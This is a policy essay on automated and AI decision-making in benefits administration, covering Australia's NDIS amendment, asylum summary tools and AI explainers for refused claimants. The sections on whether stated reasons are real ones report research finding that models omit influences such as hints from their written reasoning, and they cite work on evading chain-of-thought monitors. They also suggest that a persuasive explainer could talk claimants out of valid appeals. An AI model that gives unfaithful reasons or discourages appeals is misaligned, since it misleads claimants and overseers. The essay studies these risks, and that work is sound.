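Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill amending the scheme, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The new law allows a computer program to take administrative actions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the requirements.

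The safeguards in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) tightly limit how a program may judge a disabled person's needs. Before a program may make such a judgement, the scheme's chief executive has to publish a procedure that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case that fits none of them goes to a person. For example, a program might approve a claim for equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan. This is a fixed-rule system with a public decision tree, close to what Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002.

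The law names four provisions that the chief executive may automate. Three concern claims and payments (the scheme processes more than 660,000 claims a day), and the fourth covers how supports are grouped in existing plans. The minister can add others by an instrument that Parliament may strike down, and the department is already considering adding the age and residence requirements for joining the scheme. The department has said that computers will at least assist with the new style of support plan, due to start in April 2027, but it has not settled how far they will determine the plan.

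Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, criticised the bill as first introduced. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretionary decisions. They objected that the minister's power could in theory extend to the whole scheme. They also objected that only the chief executive, acting personally, could replace a wrong automated decision, and that the chief executive had no duty to consider requests to do so. Every example in the original memorandum, they noted, involved a program rejecting a claim. The equipment example in the revised memorandum is an approval.

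Parliament addressed some of these objections. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment requiring the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and another providing for an independent review in 2029. The later Senate amendments, summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), do not cover automation. Neither summary mentions a change to the minister's power or the chief executive's.

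The two sides also disagree about the review provisions. Santow and Sacher argued in a June commentary for UTS (2026), their university, that the bill would remove ordinary internal review for automated decisions. According to the memorandum, people keep the review rights they would have had if an official had decided. If the government is right, a participant can still challenge an automated refusal, but she first has to know that it happened. Any notice the law already requires must now disclose that a computer took the action. A decision is still valid if the notice omits this, and the law creates no new notices. A program that only recommends an outcome to an official generally needs no authorisation, so a participant may never hear about it, like a British claimant whose official relied on a score.

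The requirement that a program can detect the circumstances may matter more as programs improve. An ordinary program can compare a price with a limit, but a language model can also read a therapist's letter and report whether it recommends a wheelchair. If the agency treated that as detecting an objective fact, the public decision tree would contain the rule about recommendations but not how the model interpreted the letter, which is what a participant would dispute. The memorandum doesn't propose this, and its examples rely on prices, dates and lists.

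Plans for assessing participants' needs may repeat the aged-care problem. Under a model announced in September 2025, staff would interview each person using a tool called I-CAN, which would then generate a budget. Brennan and colleagues, relying on press reports and consultation papers, say staff could not amend the budget and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Similarly, a tribunal could order another assessment but not change the plan.

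### How language models differ from rules and scores

None of these Australian systems needs advanced AI. In other countries, officials have begun using language models on individual cases, mainly to read documents. Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews and reported in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) that the tool saved 23 minutes per case. The evaluators removed 9 per cent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. In the United States, Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build a system that reads transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommends a ruling to a human referee, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024).

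The Home Office's error rate comes from an early tool and may no longer hold. Whether asylum seekers can spot such an error is a separate question. An applicant whose summary left out a threat to her life would receive a refusal that didn't mention the threat, and she would naturally conclude that the official had disbelieved or ignored her.

An agency writes instructions for a language model in ordinary language and could publish them, but no written rule determines the model's results. The credit applicant who scored 0.62 could check that figure with two multiplications, whereas nobody can work out on paper how a model will apply an instruction to assess whether a visitor has strong ties to home. The model may also give different answers for the same file on different days.

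A language model can produce reasons whenever someone asks. It can write the refusal letter and answer questions about it at any hour, in the claimant's own language. By comparison, a fixed-rule program can print the rule it applied, and a scoring system needs extra work to turn a score into an explanation. Answering follow-up questions was one of the advantages that human officials had over older software.

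An AI system's behaviour can also change without anyone amending a rule. When the supplier switches to another version of the model, some results may change even though the agency's instructions stay the same. Investigators can still resubmit a case with one detail altered, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. But they would have to repeat each test several times, because answers vary, and they would need the version that decided the case, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

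### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, as children learn at school, which gives the correct answer but was not the method it had used.

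In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often this sort of thing happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as metadata that gave away an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent.

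A benefits file could easily contain something that works like a hint. Suppose an earlier official had written "possible fraud?" in the margin, and this note made a model more likely to refuse the claim. If the model behaved as in the experiment, it would usually give missing documents as the reason for refusal and leave out the note. The claimant would then look for documents when she needed to respond to the suspicion of fraud.

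*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The contradiction rate ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

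Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did almost perfectly on this test and badly on the one with hints. A model can be consistent and still omit an influence on its answer, so an agency that tested only for contradictions would learn little about whether its letters gave the real reasons. Hints may also be an unusually hard test, since a model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard to do without it.

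An agency that bought a model today would get a much more capable one than any of those tested, so the percentages may not apply to it. None of the tests involved benefit claims. But they do show that a fluent, sensible account of a decision can leave out what produced it. A claimant would be even further from what produced the decision, because she would normally see only a letter based on the model's reasoning.

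Without knowing what happened inside the model, a claimant can check whether the facts in the letter are true, and a program like Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's can test whether the reasons fit the regulations. Górski would probably consider that enough. But these checks wouldn't expose the note in the margin, because missing documents may be a lawful reason to refuse a claim.

### Caputo's case for cheap comprehension

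Caputo makes the most developed optimistic argument, that AI could make government both more capable and easier to oversee. He starts in 1887, when the US Congress created its first modern regulatory agency to deal with the railways. New technology kept producing problems that only experts could handle, and the courts, legislators and citizens who were supposed to supervise those experts couldn't follow their work. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. For example, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations over a case about pollution rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

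The law responded by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Judges could then check the procedure without repeating the science, but the procedures became a burden. Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to escape this by moving power to institutions that people can understand. In June 2026, for example, the court ended the rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. This makes it easier to see who is responsible. Caputo thinks the court has correctly identified the problem but that its solution weakens government's ability to deal with pandemics, climate change and AI itself.

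He wants to make government easier to understand instead of making it simpler. Earlier technologies produced standardised records, but scarce human experts still had to read them. AI can read the records, so it could translate technical material into plain language, identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on and let a judge or a citizen ask questions about a file of many thousands of pages. An agency would use AI to process claims and comments, and its overseers would use it to examine the results.

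Caputo supports this with three legal proposals. The first is a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system an agency uses in an administrative action, recording the system's purpose, the version used, and how the agency evaluated and monitored it. Stewart's right to test a system depends on the same kind of record, since a claimant can't rerun her case on a version that nobody kept or identified.

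Under the second proposal, if replacing a model amounts to changing the rule it applies, the agency would first have to go through a legal process, as it would to amend a written rule. This would extend Citron's argument, which concerns programmers who accidentally change policy, to systems that have no code to misread.

Deciding which updates count could be difficult. Suppose an agency tests a new version on 1,000 old cases with known correct answers. The old version got 50 wrong. The new one corrects 15 of those but makes five new mistakes, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent and 20 people's results change. If all five of the people now wrongly refused are paid in cash, the agency has in effect adopted a rule against cash wages, even though the update is a minor improvement by most standards. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would miss this, so a sensible trigger would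 also have to depend on who lost out and whether they had anything in common.

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would give weight to an agency's decisions if they found that it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. They would no longer defer to the agency's expertise. Caputo expects this to take fewer resources than reviewing decisions one at a time, because a single evaluation can cover many cases.

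It is also the proposal that does the least for an individual claimant. A good audit shows that a system usually works, but not whether it decided her case correctly. Audits can also protect a bad system, as the Ombudsman's 2017 report did for Robodebt. Deference would be safer if the audit had to include a random sample of refusals that nobody had appealed, and if a claimant could still win her case against a system that had passed the audit.

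Caputo says agencies could start with existing technology, provided they test it in each field. He considers it more speculative to hope that researchers will eventually be able to verify an AI system's reasoning directly, in ways that are impossible with human officials. The 2025 experiments suggest he is right to distinguish the two, because a model can summarise a file accurately even if its account of its own decisions is unreliable, and an independent reader can check the summary against the file.

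### What refused applicants made of an AI helper

Caputo writes mostly about courts, legislators and the general public. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans who had been refused food stamps at least once. The interviewees were recruited from a Reddit forum and had dealt with the programme in the previous two years, as applicants or recipients.

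The researchers built a prototype on GPT-4o and gave it a state policy manual. They instructed it to say when it was unsure. After a state policy manager and the head of a partner charity tried it, the researchers adjusted it to write for a reading age of about ten. Each participant read a simulated refusal letter, described what was confusing, and then asked the prototype questions about the letter or their own experience.

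Participants expected an AI helper to spare them some embarrassment. Caseworkers had treated some of them with suspicion, and even neutral conversations could leave people feeling guilty for asking. One participant valued the lack of social interaction, and the researchers found that people expected to feel less watched and speak more freely. That could help people understand more, because someone ashamed to ask a caseworker what "gross income" means may be willing to ask a program. In research that Jo and colleagues cite, 27 per cent of people who probably qualified for food stamps but didn't claim them named stigma as an obstacle.

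Jo and colleagues found that systems like this helper also create new burdens of learning, complying and coping emotionally, which depend largely on how much people trust the systems. Some participants seemed to trust them more than the evidence justified, and participants often had no clear basis for preferring a caseworker or an AI. The researchers recommend publishing performance figures so that applicants can base these judgments on evidence.

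The interviews show how some applicants think such a tool would feel to use, but not whether it improves understanding, because nobody tested what participants learned from the prototype or compared it with a caseworker. The group was also unusual, since nine of the ten had a university or professional degree and most were confident with computers. The Austrian job-seekers who scored no better than chance after reading a carefully designed explanation might have had a very different experience.

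### Wrong answers about official procedures

A helper most needs to be right about procedure, because a claimant who misses a deadline can lose a good case. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November 2026 American elections. In October, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit reported comparable results from the website.

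These findings are about voting, so applying them to benefits is an extrapolation. It could be too pessimistic, because an agency would give its helper the official manual, as Jo and colleagues did, instead of relying on a general chatbot. It could also be too optimistic, because polling places and registration deadlines are published and the same for many people, whereas the right answer about an appeal often depends on the date of one person's letter and what she has already sent in.

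Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If a claimant asks three questions and each answer has a 14 per cent chance of being wrong, she has about a 36 per cent chance of receiving at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.86³). Real errors probably cluster on certain topics, so her actual risk could be lower, but agencies should still test whole conversations as well as single answers.

Call centres also make mistakes, as people who rang about Robodebt found. A fair test would compare the helper's error rate with the helpline's on the same questions, which an agency could easily do by having testers put the questions to both. The agency would also need to decide who bears the consequences of a mistake. If a government helper gives a claimant the wrong deadline and she relies on it, the simplest remedy is to accept her late appeal and keep the transcript as proof.

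### Explanations that persuade

Even an accurate explanation can mislead through emphasis. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A model that persuasive can presumably also convince some people that appealing a decision isn't worth the trouble.

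That is a conjecture, since the study didn't involve benefits or appeals. A wrongly refused claimant has a much stronger motive to resist than someone deciding about a donation, and she may know that the decision is wrong. But many claimants are unsure of their case, and an official explanation carries authority. Experiments have found that people can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one.

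The effect could be hard to see in an agency's statistics. In the earlier example, an office wrongly refuses 100 people out of 1,000 and receives 80 appeals from them. If a persuasive helper talked 20 of the 80 out of appealing, the appeal rate would fall from 8 per cent to 6. The agency might report that people were understanding its decisions better, even though those 20 had given up money they were owed.

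Nobody would have to intend this. An agency that judged its helper by how satisfied people were, or by how few appealed, would tend to keep the version that talked the most people out of appealing. Judging the helper by how many mistakes it helped people find would create the opposite pressure. Researchers could test the conjecture fairly directly by giving volunteers refusals that contain a known error, having some read a plain letter and others talk to a helper, and counting how many in each group would appeal.

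Persuasion could also do some good. People sometimes spend months fighting a correct decision, and a patient explanation might spare them the effort. But the same skill works equally well on people who received a wrong decision, and the helper usually can't tell which kind a claimant received. If the error is in the claimant's record, the helper will repeat it with confidence.

### Whether rules would grow more complicated

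Complicated rules create work for government today, because staff need training, confused claimants telephone, and some cases end in appeals. This work puts some pressure on agencies and legislators to keep rules simple. If AI took over most of it, a benefit with three conditions could become one with thirty, and an AI helper would explain to each person the few that applied to her.

She might well understand the decision in her case better than before. But she would depend on the helper for this, and an applicant who had no telephone or didn't trust the machine would be worse off than under the three conditions. Neighbours, charities and journalists would also find it harder to notice that a rule was unfair, because few of them could understand the whole scheme. Bovens and Zouridis's proposal to publish decision trees depends on someone being able to read them.

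No direct evidence supports this prediction, but Caputo's history offers some indirect support, since he describes government growing more complex each time it became more capable. He would reply that AI is different because it can also help reduce the complexity, and lawmakers could indeed use it to find and remove contradictory or redundant provisions. Whether AI makes the rules simpler or more complex depends on whether anyone in government benefits from simpler rules once complicated ones are cheap to administer.

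### Whose side the explainer is on

The agency that made a decision will usually also control the system that explains it. Officials could instruct that system to mention the right of appeal in its first answer, to mention it only when asked, or to steer people towards a form. A single line in a model's instructions could have a similar effect to Robodebt's missing telephone number.

An auditor could at least read that line. The habits of call centre staff are much harder to inspect, so publishing an explainer's instructions and a sample of its conversations would make this part of government more open than it used to be. Canada already requires federal departments to explain a system's role in higher-impact refusals, but an explainer that answers questions after the decision might not count as part of it.

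A claimant could instead use an assistant of her own. It would have no reason to discourage an appeal, and it could do much of the work that Edwards and Veale thought individuals would never have the time or expertise to do. If the law gave her Stewart's 50 test queries, for example, the assistant could choose useful ones in seconds. It could also read the disability scheme's published procedures and check them against her circumstances.

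A claimant's own AI assistant wouldn't have her file. Stewart's court cases suggest that evidence matters more than explanation, and an assistant that has only what she has told it can do little about a wrong entry in a database she has never seen. The agency's assistant can read the file, but it acts for the agency. A general chatbot may also get the procedure wrong, and the company that supplies it has commercial interests of its own.

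Governments could combine the two by giving claimants their records in a form that an assistant of their choice can read, and by paying for an independent assistant for people who have none. For the British parents who lost Child Benefit, such an assistant would only have had to point out that the sole evidence against them was a missing return flight and that travel data are often incomplete, and tell them to send in a payslip, or perhaps an airline ticket or a letter from a school. An assistant run by HMRC could have told them the same things, but only if the officials who wrote its instructions had been willing to mention that the data were unreliable.
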